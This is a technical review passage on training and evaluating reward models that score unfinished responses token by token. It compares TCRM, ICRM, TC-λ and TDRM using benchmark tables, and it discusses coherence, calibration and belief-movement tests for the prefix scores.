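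In *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, the source of a response reveals whether it was preferred. The dataset was meant to teach evaluators not to prefer polished but wrong answers. GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote all the rejected responses, either with deliberate errors or in answer to a slightly different question. The preferred responses came from GPT-3.5 or from the reference answers in older datasets. A reward model that learned to penalise GPT-4's style would score well on these pairs without detecting any errors.

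The WildGuardMix pairs are easy for another reason. Each contains a refusal and a response that complies with the request, and the first few words usually show which is which. The refusal is preferred if the request is harmful and rejected if it is harmless. Liu and colleagues also kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model judged correctly.

These clues cannot account for most of TCRM's accuracy at the halfway token. The three smaller subsets make up about 29 per cent of the data. If the test set has the same mix, a model that judged all of those pairs correctly at the halfway token would still need 84 per cent accuracy on the Magpie pairs to reach 88.9 per cent overall.

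Style may still matter within the Magpie pairs, because the same language model can answer a question once with headings and once without, and ArmoRM may score one format higher. ArmoRM's preferences are probably also easier to predict than people's, because one model applies the same function to every response. On HH-RLHF, which has human labels, TCRM's middle accuracy is only 66.1 per cent.

Length is another possible clue, because the halfway token comes later in a longer response. If longer responses win more often, a model whose scores rise with every token would pick the right response more often than chance at the two halfway points, without judging the quality of the first half. Such scores could also be coherent, since a response that has reached its 300th token is bound to be long.

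A few examples do show TCRM responding to content. Nikulkov gave a model a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. The score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed. In another test, the score for "Rome" as the capital of Italy fell when the answer continued with "GA", making it a city in the US state of Georgia. Style cannot explain the drop in the Fibonacci list, but hand-picked examples are weak evidence about the average pair. Middle accuracy on the Magpie pairs alone, with both responses cut after the same number of tokens, would be a better test.

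### Results on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (2025) is a benchmark that tests reward models on finished responses in several areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. It can therefore show whether training on prefixes also improves the final score on unfamiliar data. Nikulkov reports these overall scores:

| Base model (billions of parameters) | Ordinary | TCRM | TC-λ | ImplicitPRM |
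|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6) | 22.4 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3 (1.7) | 28.7 | 37.2 | 44.5 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 47.4 | 53.2 | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3 (14) | 72.2 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 73.4 | 74.4 | not reported | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 67.3 | 68.1 | 67.6 | 52.5 |

TCRM has the highest score for three of the four larger models, but at 14 billion parameters it comes third, behind TC-λ and the ordinary model. These results only partly support Nikulkov's claim that TCRM consistently beats the alternatives at larger scale. TCRM beats ordinary training by 6 to 9 points for the three smallest models in the table, while for the other three the difference ranges from −1.1 to +1.0.

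TC-λ's score rises from 48.5 at 8 billion parameters to 72.6 at 14 billion, although the paper also describes it as getting worse on larger models. ImplicitPRM is the method that stops improving. Nikulkov highlights gains in safety and "focus", another benchmark category. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improves from 57.8 to 74.4 on safety, and the 14-billion-parameter model improves by 3 to 4 points in both categories, but both scores fall slightly for Llama.

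TCRM therefore gives much better prefix scores and makes the final score little or no worse, but the evidence that it improves the final score of a large model is weak.

### Using the probability of the next token

TCRM's smoothness penalty has the same weight at every token. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2025) introduced ICRM, which instead links neighbouring scores more tightly when the next token was probable. It appeared ten months before Nikulkov's paper.

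They start from the same condition as TCRM, that a prefix's reward is the average of the rewards that can follow it, weighted by their probabilities. Let P be the probability of the actual next token, r′ the reward after it, and r̄ the average reward after all the other possible tokens. Then

r = P r′ + (1 − P) r̄

and so r − r′ = (1 − P)(r̄ − r′). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a token with a probability of 0.95 can change the reward by at most 0.05. A token with a probability of 0.1 can change it by up to 0.9, although it may not change it at all.

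ICRM does not enforce this equation directly. It first converts each prefix score into a number p between 0 and 1, by subtracting the average score over the other response in the pair and applying σ. It then trains every prefix of the preferred response towards 1 and every prefix of the rejected response towards 0. For two neighbouring prefixes of a preferred response, the loss is

−P × (p_after log p_before + p_before log p_after)

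The optimiser treats the factors outside the logarithms as constants. For a rejected response, 1 − p replaces p throughout. If p is 0.6 before a token and 0.8 after it, the loss is 0.49 when the token's probability was 0.9, and 0.05 when it was 0.1. Training therefore affects a prefix's score most when the next token was probable and the neighbouring score already agrees with the label.

This loss does not train prefix scores to be expected values. Suppose 60 per cent of the responses that share a prefix are preferred ones, and the neighbouring prefixes all have p = 0.6. The preferred responses then have a total weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the rejected ones 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the best p is 0.36 / 0.52 = 0.69. Once the neighbours also reach 0.69, the best p becomes 0.77, and it keeps rising towards 1. Limited training and the ordinary preference loss, which has nine times the weight,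 may hold this back in practice. But the method favours overconfident prefix scores, which could be good for ranking and still make a poor value function.

The probabilities have to come from a language model. Public preference data contain responses from many models, some of which are unavailable, so Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a substitute model on the training responses. Including the probabilities lengthened a training step for a 2-billion-parameter reward model from 4.6 to 5.4 seconds.

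### Benchmark and policy results for ICRM

The baseline is GRM, a reward model that also trains on a language-modelling loss to help it generalise. Zhou and colleagues tested GRM with and without their loss on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*. The first five rows use the score at the last token. The last two use a weighted average of the scores near the end of the response, where each step back from the last token multiplies the weight by the stated factor.

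| Base model and training data | GRM | ICRM |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 4,000 pairs | 59.5 | 61.3 |
| Gemma 2B, 10,000 pairs | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | 73.2 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Skywork and 40,000 other pairs | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| The same Llama models, averaged with factor 0.5 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| The same Llama models, averaged with factor 0.9 | 76.0 | 86.9 |

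On the last-token score, ICRM gains up to 2.8 points with Gemma and 0.5 with Llama. The weighted averages are more informative about prefixes. With a factor of 0.9, the last token has only about a tenth of the weight, and GRM's accuracy drops by 10 points while ICRM's stays the same. ICRM's scores just before the end are therefore much more reliable. But the last 22 tokens carry 90 per cent of the weight, so the test covers little more than the end.

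The idea behind the method is to use the probability of the next token, but removing that probability lowered accuracy only from 75.8 to 75.2 per cent in the experiment with 40,000 pairs. Removing the weights based on neighbouring scores lowered accuracy to 73.5 per cent, close to GRM's 73.0. A simpler penalty on the absolute difference between neighbouring scores reached only 73.3 per cent. Zhou and colleagues had expected this because making arbitrary scores agree with each other does not make them meaningful. Similarly, in TCRM's ablations, a light smoothness penalty by itself removed most of the jumps between tokens but barely raised middle accuracy.

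Zhou and colleagues then used each reward model to train a policy. They generated eight responses to each prompt with Gemma 2B, then trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones using direct preference optimization. On about 500 new prompts, a separate reward model scored the ICRM policy's response higher in 50.6 per cent of cases and the GRM policy's higher in 47.3 per cent. This 3.3-point difference has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The average scores were almost identical, at 0.678 and 0.676. The ICRM policy's responses were shorter, which may mean that ICRM relied less on length when scoring.

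Choosing among finished responses gave somewhat clearer gains. With 16 Llama solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems, ICRM picked a correct one 50.0 per cent of the time and GRM 45.0 per cent. With two or four solutions, the difference was less than half a percentage point. On general prompts, the judge preferred ICRM's choice from eight Llama responses in 19.8 per cent of cases and GRM's in 15.0 per cent, with ties in the rest. All these experiments used only the scores of finished responses. They show a modest benefit from training on prefixes, but they do not test whether the prefix scores could guide a policy.

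## Measurement: testing whether prefix scores are coherent

Middle accuracy tests only whether a model ranks unfinished responses correctly, whereas coherence is a claim about the scores themselves. Nikulkov therefore also reports the average squared step and the average squared gap to the final score. For a response with scores r_0 to r_K, they are

mean squared step delta = Σ (r_k − r_{k−1})² / K

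mean squared final delta = Σ (r_k − r_K)² / K

with both sums running from k = 1 to K.

### Why small deltas are not enough

A model that gives every text the same score is useless, but its step delta is zero. Nikulkov's ablations include a less extreme case, a Llama model trained with only the smoothness penalty at a weight of 0.1. Its step delta is 0.05, slightly below the full TCRM's 0.06, but its final delta is 4.60, compared with 1.22 for the full TCRM, and its middle accuracy is much lower.

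The final delta measures prediction better, but its ideal value is not zero, because the rest of the response is uncertain. In the example about whether 91 is prime, even the correct score for "Yes" has an average squared gap of 4 from the final score. A final delta of zero would mean that the first few tokens determined the score of the whole response.

Both deltas also depend on the scale of the scores, so halving every score divides both deltas by four without changing any ranking. TCRM has the lowest final delta of the four methods at every model size, which Nikulkov considers the strongest evidence that its scores approximate the expected final score. That inference is safe only if the methods' final scores have a similar spread.

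The transfer experiments are a reason to interpret a low final delta cautiously. On the Skywork test pairs, a TCRM trained on UltraFeedback has a final delta of 0.45, compared with 1.23 for one trained on Skywork, yet the Skywork-trained model is much more accurate at the halfway token. Nikulkov calls the low delta surprising. It may be low because a model's final scores vary less on unfamiliar data, which would make them easier to predict. Dividing the final delta by the variance of the final scores for the same prompt would remove the effect of scale.

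### Comparing the two deltas

The ratio of the two deltas does not depend on scale, and coherence predicts roughly what it should be. Let X_t be a coherent score after t tokens and d_j = X_j − X_{j−1} the change at token j. The gap between the score at token t and the final score is the sum of the later changes:

X_K − X_t = d_{t+1} + d_{t+2} + … + d_K

Squaring this sum gives the square of each change, plus a product 2d_i d_j for every pair with i < j. Just before token j, the earlier change d_i is already known, and coherence requires d_j to average zero over the possible next tokens. Every product therefore averages zero, which leaves

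E[(X_K − X_t)² | prefix] = E[d_{t+1}² + … + d_K² | prefix]

The expected squared gap between a prefix's score and the final score equals the expected sum of the squared steps still to come. After "No", for example, the only remaining step is +1 with probability 0.75 or −3 with probability 0.25, so both quantities equal 3.

The squared gaps can be summed over all the prefixes of a response. A change at token 5 affects the gaps at only the few prefixes before it, while a change at token 200 affects about 200 of them. On average, the total is the sum of each squared step multiplied by its position. Dividing by the sum of the squared steps gives the average position of the movement. For responses of similar length, this average is the final delta divided by the step delta, and it is about half the length if the movement is spread evenly.

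For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio is 13.62 / 9.18 ≈ 1.5 for the ordinary reward model and 1.22 / 0.06 ≈ 20 for TCRM. According to Liu and colleagues, the average Skywork response is 527 tokens. If the score moved evenly across a response of that length, the ratio would be about 260. The averages for the subsets range from 222 to 690 tokens, and the lowest average would still give a ratio of 111.

| Base model (billions of parameters) | Ordinary | TCRM | TC-λ |
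|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6) | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 (1.7) | 1.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 2.5 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 2.5 | 9.7 | 11 |
| Qwen3 (14) | 2.9 | 34 to 57 | 23 to 30 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 2.1 | 22 to 69 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 1.5 | 19 to 22 | 34 to 38 |

These ratios are rough calculations from Nikulkov's published averages and do not appear in the paper. The ranges show how much rounding matters when the step delta is small. Mixed response lengths add an error of unknown size, but that error would have to be very large to explain a ratio of 20.

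A coherent model could have a ratio of 20 if nearly all the movement in its scores came in the first few dozen tokens. The gap to the final score would then be small for most of the response. But Nikulkov's plots show the error falling smoothly until the end, so small random fluctuations are a more likely explanation for the ratio.

Very little noise is enough to produce this ratio. Suppose a coherent score with a ratio of 260 also has independent noise of variance s² at every token before the last. The noise adds s² to each squared gap and 2s² to each squared step, because a step is the difference between two noisy scores. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.17 points would reproduce the deltas of the Llama TCRM, and would make up 2 per cent of the final delta and more than 90 per cent of the step delta.

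Under these assumptions, TCRM's score could be close to the right level at most tokens even if its changes from one token to the next were mostly noise. Over a single token, noise would contribute about 12 times as much as signal to the squared change. Over 50 tokens, signal would contribute about four times as much as noise, because the signal accumulates and the noise does not. This supports Nikulkov's suggestion to combine token rewards into sentences or steps.

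A ratio near half the length would not prove coherence either. The model trained with only the smoothness penalty has a ratio of about 90, which is closer to 260 than TCRM's ratio is, even though its prefix scores are much worse than TCRM's. A constant offset could cause this. If every unfinished response scores 2 points too low, each squared gap grows by about 4, but the offset adds only one large step, at the end. The offset therefore raises the ratio and can cancel the effect of noise, which lowers it.

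The ratio can also be too high. For ImplicitPRM it is at least 950 at every model size, and more than 2,200 for Llama, where step deltas are tiny but the final delta is 56.72. An average position cannot exceed the length of the longest response, and Nikulkov capped responses at 1,024 tokens, so the Llama scores must drift, with many small steps in the same direction. The theory predicts drift in totals of log-probability ratios, which are coherent only after exponentiation.

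### Bias, error and correlation

In an appendix, Nikulkov also tests the expected-score condition more directly, by comparing the prefix score at each of 100 relative positions in the response with the final score, separately for preferred and rejected responses.

The difference between a prefix's score and the finished response's score should average zero. Early in a response, the model scores preferred responses too low and rejected ones too high, and both errors shrink as the response continues. A model with correct prefix scores would show the same pattern, because the groups are selected by outcome. Suppose responses that start with "No" get an average final score of 3, but one that people prefer gets 4 and one they reject gets 0. The correct score for "No" is 3, which is too low for the preferred response and too high for the rejected one. Only a model that could see the future would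 be unbiased within each group, so the useful test is the average over both groups.

Even that average can mislead at relative positions, because the midpoint of a response is unknown until the response ends. Suppose half of all responses stop at token 20 and score 0, the other half continue to token 200 and score 4, and nothing distinguishes the two kinds at token 10. The coherent score at token 10 is then 2. Token 10 is the midpoint of the short responses, so their score there is 2 points too high. The midpoint of the long responses is token 100, where the score is already 4, so their bias is 0. The average bias at the halfway point is therefore +1, although the scores are coherent. Comparing prefixes after a fixed number of tokens avoids this.

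The second test is whether the squared error falls as the prefix grows, and it does. Coherent scores must show this fall because fewer steps remain, but almost any method that pulls earlier scores towards the final one also produces it. For rejected responses, the error falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Nikulkov attributes this to the fact that a mistake can reveal a bad response early, whereas a missing answer becomes certain only near the end.

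The error does not reach zero just before the end, because the end token often changes the score sharply. Nikulkov considers this natural, since the response could still have continued with right or wrong information. That justifies a large jump only if the policy was unlikely to stop there. Suppose stopping now would give a final score of 4 and continuing would give 3 on average. If the policy stops here 90 per cent of the time, the coherent score beforehand is 3.9, and the end token should add only 0.1. Large jumps after obviously complete answers would be incoherent. They could arise because the preference loss acts only on the end token and the penalties are too weak to make the preceding scores consistent with the final one. Comparing the size of each jump with the probability of stopping would distinguish the two explanations.

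The third test uses the residual, which is the final score minus the prefix score. If the prefix score is the expected final score, the residual should be uncorrelated with anything known at that point, including the prefix score itself. Nikulkov finds a positive correlation between the residual and the prefix score, so high prefix scores tend to be followed by even higher final scores, and low ones by even lower final scores.

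This is a real failure, and it means the scores are too close to their average. In the example about 91, suppose a model gives "No" a score of 2.4 and "Yes" a score of 0.9, instead of 3 and 0. The average over both openings is still the correct 1.8, but the final score averages 0.6 above the score for "No" and 0.9 below the score for "Yes". Doubling each score's distance from 1.8 would correct both.

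Nikulkov interprets the correlation as a sign that the model does not make full use of the text it has read. But a model can fail to use information without producing any such correlation, for instance by scoring both openings 1.8. The test detects scores that respond too weakly to information the model evidently does use. Using relative positions could produce some of the correlation, as in the example with short and long responses. Splitting the responses by preference makes the correlation more negative, because among preferred responses, those with the weakest beginnings must have improved the most. Noise in the prefix scores also makes it more negative, so the underreaction has to be strong enough to outweigh both effects.

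### Sampling many endings

Coherence depends on the average score over all possible endings of a prefix, but a dataset usually contains only one ending for each prefix. The most direct test is to sample many completions of the same prefix from the continuation policy, score each response, and compare the average with the prefix score.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) checks process reward models against estimates of the true chance of success from each prefix. A language model writes eight solutions to each question, then continues every prefix of each solution eight times. The share of correct continuations is the estimate. Such a share is right on average, but only for the policy that wrote the samples, as *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) explains for sampled answers.

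Eight continuations give a noisy estimate. If the true chance is 50 per cent, the share has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so a perfect reward model would appear to be wrong by about that much at a typical prefix. Researchers need to subtract the expected squared difference, 0.25 / 8 = 0.03, from the measured squared error before they judge the model. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* accounts for this noise in training by treating the true chance as a hidden quantity that the sampled continuations only partly reveal.

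For TCRM, it is also unclear which policy should generate the continuations. Most of its training pairs contain only the best and worst of five responses from a Llama model. New continuations from the same model would also include ordinary responses, so their average score could differ. A mismatch might then come from how the data were selected rather than from a fault in training. Training and testing on unselected responses from a single policy would avoid this problem.

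### Calibration curves

Another test takes less compute because it needs only one ending per prefix. It groups prefixes with similar scores and plots each group's average final score against its average prefix score. If the scores are coherent, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. If the prefix scores stay too close to the overall average, the line is steeper.

Davidov and colleagues noted that their estimates of success might be miscalibrated, and corrected for this with isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls. The correction matters when a developer wants to stop at a stated chance of success, but not when the aim is to abandon the worst 20 per cent of attempts, because that depends only on their ranking.

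A calibration curve does not show whether the scores use the available information. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), which studies robots, uses a sequential version of the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the outcome. This score is the sum of a calibration error and the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the prediction is known.

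If any denial that 91 is prime counts as correct, the chance of success is 1 after "No" and 0.5 after "Yes".

| Score after "No" / "Yes" | Calibration error | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0.5 (correct) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 / 0.65 (timid) | 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.115 |
| 0.8 / 0.8 (ignores the opening) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The model that ignores the opening is perfectly calibrated and still predicts worse than the timid one.

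Calibration also has to hold at every length. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tested a judge that scores a coding agent's unfinished work against a rubric. The judge scored one attempt at each of 500 software problems every 10 steps, up to step 100. Its confidence rose as the attempts went on, but its predictions did not improve to match. Such scores can rank attempts that have run for the same number of steps, but the change in score between two steps of one attempt is not a reliable reward, because it includes the rise in confidence.

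### Testing how much beliefs move

The martingale identity also underlies a test from economics. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) uses it to judge whether a person updates their beliefs rationally, even when the evidence they saw is unknown. For a belief π that an event will happen, the paper defines movement as the sum of squared changes in π, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), the variance of a 0-or-1 outcome. If the person updates rationally, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

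A draft by Augenblick and Rabin (2019) illustrates this with someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads. The belief starts at 25 per cent. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0 and the movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50 per cent and then goes to 0 or 100 per cent, and the movement is 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

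Dividing average movement by average uncertainty reduction gives a number that should be 1. For more than 3,000 people who forecast geopolitical events, it was 1.2. For prices in a large sports betting market, it was close to 1 after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the Llama TCRM moves about 13 times as much as it should, given its gaps to the final score and assuming coherent movement would be spread evenly.

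A person who ignores a piece of evidence still passes the test, like the model that scores both openings 1.8. A steady trend in one sequence also does not prove irrationality. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and a 1 per cent chance of a fatal error at each. The chance of success starts at 61 per cent and rises slightly with every correct step, so successful proofs show only small increases. Rare, large drops in failed proofs balance these increases, so a sample with too few failures would wrongly suggest drift. Augenblick and Rabin therefore advise using the standard statistical test only when total movement across the data is at least 3.

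If a score has no fixed limits, large movements alone don't show that it is incoherent. Repeated jumps between 0.01 and 0.99 are suspicious for a probability, but they can be rational for an expected value if there is a tiny chance of an enormous gain or loss. The identity still holds, with the variance of the final value in place of π(1 − π). A probability of correctness determines this variance, but a preference score doesn't, so the variance has to be estimated, for example from sampled continuations.

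Researchers have recently applied these ideas to the beliefs that language models express. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses the martingale property to define stable beliefs across a model's successive answers. *Martingale Score* (2025) regresses each change in belief on the belief before it. The slope should be zero, and a positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall. Nikulkov's residual test is similar, but its residual contains all the remaining changes instead of only the next one.

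Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both the slope and the movement test in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. Five language models chose batches of experiments, saw the results and chose again. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought it was that each option belonged to the best candidate. The beliefs moved too much and the slope was negative, so the models overreacted to new data. The earlier work on the slope found instead that models became entrenched in their first views when they reasoned without new data.

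Estimating beliefs from text adds noise, which makes even a rational agent seem to overreact. In a simulation of such an agent, Akke and colleagues measured a slope of −0.035 and excess movement of 0.024, when both should have been zero. Their corrections brought the figures to 0.002 and −0.001. They estimated the noise from reversals, since a random error that raises one reading makes the next change more negative.

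That correction would be a mistake for a reward model. Its scores are exact outputs, so a jump that reverses at the next token is part of the signal a policy would receive in training, not measurement error. Subtracting it would hide the incoherence the test is meant to find.

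## Experiment: training on correct and incorrect solutions

When the final reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, a coherent prefix score is the probability that the continuation policy will reach the right answer.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model to give scores of this kind before TCRM. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on grade-school word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. They then trained a separate verifier, which they describe as a "token-level value function", to predict this label after every token. At test time, they sampled 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier scored highest. This improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

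For comparison, Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier that predicted the label only after the last token. It learned faster at first but soon overfitted, while the token-level verifier kept improving and ended up performing better. They suggest that predicting at every token encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the right answer. They also found that a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, so the verifiers may have relied on fairly coarse cues.

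### Learning from later predictions

Copying the final label onto every token is Monte Carlo learning, and the label is a noisy target early in a solution. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, reduce this noise with TC-λ, the method that Nikulkov later used as a baseline. They start from the coherence condition for probabilities:

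p(label | prefix) = E[p(label | prefix + next token)]

TC-λ works backwards from the end of a sequence. The target after the last token is the label itself. For each earlier token t, the target is

z_t = λ z_{t+1} + (1 − λ) p_{t+1}

where p_{t+1} is the model's current prediction one token later. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between z_t and the prediction p_t, with z_t held fixed.

Suppose a correct solution has four tokens, the model predicts success with probabilities 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 after each token in turn, and λ = 0.9. The last target is 1. In reverse order, the earlier targets are 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, 0.92 and 0.89. With λ = 1, every target would be 1, as in the method of Cobbe and colleagues. With λ = 0, each target except the last would be the next prediction.

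To show why later predictions can help, Maystre and colleagues analyse a process with several layers of W states each. A path starts at a random state in the first layer, moves to a random state in each following layer, and then succeeds or fails with equal probability. The direct estimate for a first-layer state uses only the outcomes of paths that started there. The indirect estimate averages the estimates for the states that follow, which use paths from every starting state.

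With 10 states per layer and 10,000 paths, each first-layer state has about 1,000 outcomes of its own, so the direct estimate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The indirect estimate effectively uses all 10,000 outcomes, so its standard error is only 0.5 points. In general, with W states per layer and enough data, the indirect estimate's expected squared error is W times smaller than the direct estimate's.

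Text has no such crossings, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix. Any benefit for text must therefore come from the network treating similar prefixes alike. Maystre and colleagues accept that their theorem does not strictly apply to language models and rely on experiments instead.

Their main experiments use a language model with 125 million parameters to classify documents from the first 4 tokens, the first 16 tokens or the whole text. The cells give accuracy at these three lengths, in per cent.

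| Dataset (number of classes) | Trained at the last token | Same label at every token | TC-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts (23) | 16.7 / 45.0 / 80.6 | 30.5 / 65.5 / 81.1 | 33.7 / 68.3 / 81.8 |
| Newsgroup posts (20) | 6.5 / 9.4 / 87.9 | 27.7 / 40.1 / 89.0 | 33.4 / 44.7 / 88.5 |
| Film reviews (2) | 56.6 / 68.4 / 94.7 | 63.5 / 74.7 / 94.4 | 64.7 / 75.7 / 94.9 |
| News articles (4) | 54.4 / 78.3 / 94.8 | 80.0 / 92.6 / 94.8 | 81.4 / 93.0 / 95.0 |

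Most of the improvement on short prefixes comes from training at every token. TC-λ adds another 1 to 6 points at 4 tokens and makes little difference on full texts. On the medical abstracts, a model trained without later predictions had to be about ten times larger to match TC-λ. The best λ for full texts was between 0.8 and 0.98, a lookahead of roughly 5 to 50 tokens.

Maystre and colleagues also trained verifiers on GSM8K, a set of word problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected. A small Qwen model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem for training. The TC-λ verifier ranked a random correct solution above a random incorrect one almost 70 per cent of the time, using only the first 8 tokens of each.

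The researchers used these early scores to save computation. Their method generates the first 10 tokens of twice as many solutions as it needs, completes the half with the higher early scores and returns the solution with the highest final score. It reached the same accuracy as ordinary best-of-N selection with 23 to 33 per cent fewer tokens.

However, training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions changes what the scores mean. Suppose the solver gets a problem right 80 per cent of the time, but 90 per cent of the time after a particular opening. The opening raises the odds of success from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. With balanced data, the coherent score for that opening is therefore 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.69, not 0.9. Openings to the same problem keep their ranking, but a stopping rule with a threshold on the chance of success would need the real probability.

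Nikulkov's version of TC-λ differs from the original in a similar way. It adds a squared-error penalty on unbounded scores to the preference loss, because this worked better than cross-entropy. Its weaker results in Nikulkov's comparison therefore don't show how well TC-λ works with correctness labels.

### Step labels with temporal-difference targets

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, apply temporal-difference learning to process reward models. Their training data contain a correctness label for every step, so this is not a method for learning step values from final answers alone. Before the last step, the target for step t is

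r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1} r_{t+n−1} + γ^n V(s_{t+n})

clamped to the range from 0 to 1. Here n is the number of steps the target looks ahead, and V is the model's own output, a number between 0 and 1.

The reward r_t depends on the step's label and length. A cosine curve assigns correct steps a reward between 1 and 2 and incorrect steps a reward between −10 and 0. Zhang, Cai and colleagues chose this curve to stabilise the length of the reasoning. Their description contradicts their formula on whether longer steps get larger rewards and penalties, but the ranges are the same either way.

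With n = 1, TDRM targets are nearly the same as ordinary step labels, not success probabilities. A correct step has a reward of at least 1 and V cannot be negative, so the clamped target is always 1. The target is 1 even if the policy then has only a 50% chance of solving the problem, in which case a coherent score would be 0.5. For an incorrect step, the target is 0 unless the penalty is smaller than the discounted value of the next state, which is at most 1.

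Looking further ahead brings later steps into the target, but with odd results. Ignoring discounting, a correct step with a reward of 1.5 has its target clamped to 0 if the next step has a reward of −6. An incorrect step with a reward of −1 has its target clamped to 1 if two correct steps with rewards of 1.5 follow. A target for the probability of success would instead have no discounting, no rewards before the end and a final reward of 1 or 0, so it would need no clamp.

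Zhang, Cai and colleagues compare TDRM with ScalarPRM, a process reward model trained directly on the step labels. The average temporal-difference error is 0.174 for TDRM and 0.281 for ScalarPRM. They also estimate a local Lipschitz constant, which is the change in score between neighbouring steps divided by a measure of the distance between the model's internal representations of those steps. This constant is 0.2741 for TDRM and 0.3331 for ScalarPRM.

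Both results show that TDRM's scores are smoother, but not that they are more accurate. TDRM gives much lower scores to the steps that ScalarPRM rates highly, and narrowing the range of scores reduces both measures. The Lipschitz calculation also has a problem, because the paper describes its distance measure as cosine similarity, which is larger for closer states.

Selecting among finished solutions is a more useful test. A Mistral model wrote the candidate solutions, and each reward model picked one per problem. ScalarORM is a reward model trained only on the final state.

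| Test and base of the reward model | Candidates | ScalarORM | ScalarPRM | TDRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 128 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,024 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 43.2 |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 42.8 | 44.8 | 45.6 |
| GSM8K | 128 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 73.2 |

TDRM leads in four of the five rows, beating ScalarPRM by about 1 to 2 points. In the paper's comparison of look-ahead lengths, one-step targets give the 58.4, while two-step and three-step targets give 56.2 and 56.8. The largest gain on MATH-500 therefore comes from the version with the least information about the rest of the solution.

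In tree search, a language model writes several possible next steps and the reward model chooses which to keep. Zhang, Cai and colleagues report improvements of up to 23.7 per cent on MATH-500, and TDRM's accuracy rises as the number of options per step grows from 2 to 16.

Policy training combines TDRM's score with a check of the final answer, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. The published algorithm uses TDRM's score at only one point, just before the final state, and adds it to the reward for the whole response. GRPO then assigns the same advantage to every token, so the experiment tests TDRM as an additional score for the whole solution and doesn't test whether it can assign credit to individual steps.

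The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Every policy trained on the same 2,500 problems.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer check only | ScalarPRM only | TDRM only | TDRM and answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.2 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 23.8 |
| GLM4-9B | 36.8 | 40.8 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 41.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 73.7 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 76.7 |
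| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.1 | 35.8 | 35.1 | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.5 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 27.5 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 39.2 | 43.2 | 46.4 | 39.3 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.3 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 67.4 |

The combination beats the answer check alone for all eight models, by 0.1 to 6.5 points. Some of these gains come from very few problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the 2.7-point gain comes from solving four more of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition.

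The results do not show that temporal-difference targets caused the gains, because Zhang, Cai and colleagues did not combine ScalarPRM with the answer check. When each reward model is used without that check, TDRM does better than ScalarPRM for three policies, ties for one and does worse for four, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it is 18 points behind. Smoother scores evidently did not make the reward safer for a policy to maximise.

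### Multiplying the chances of a sound step

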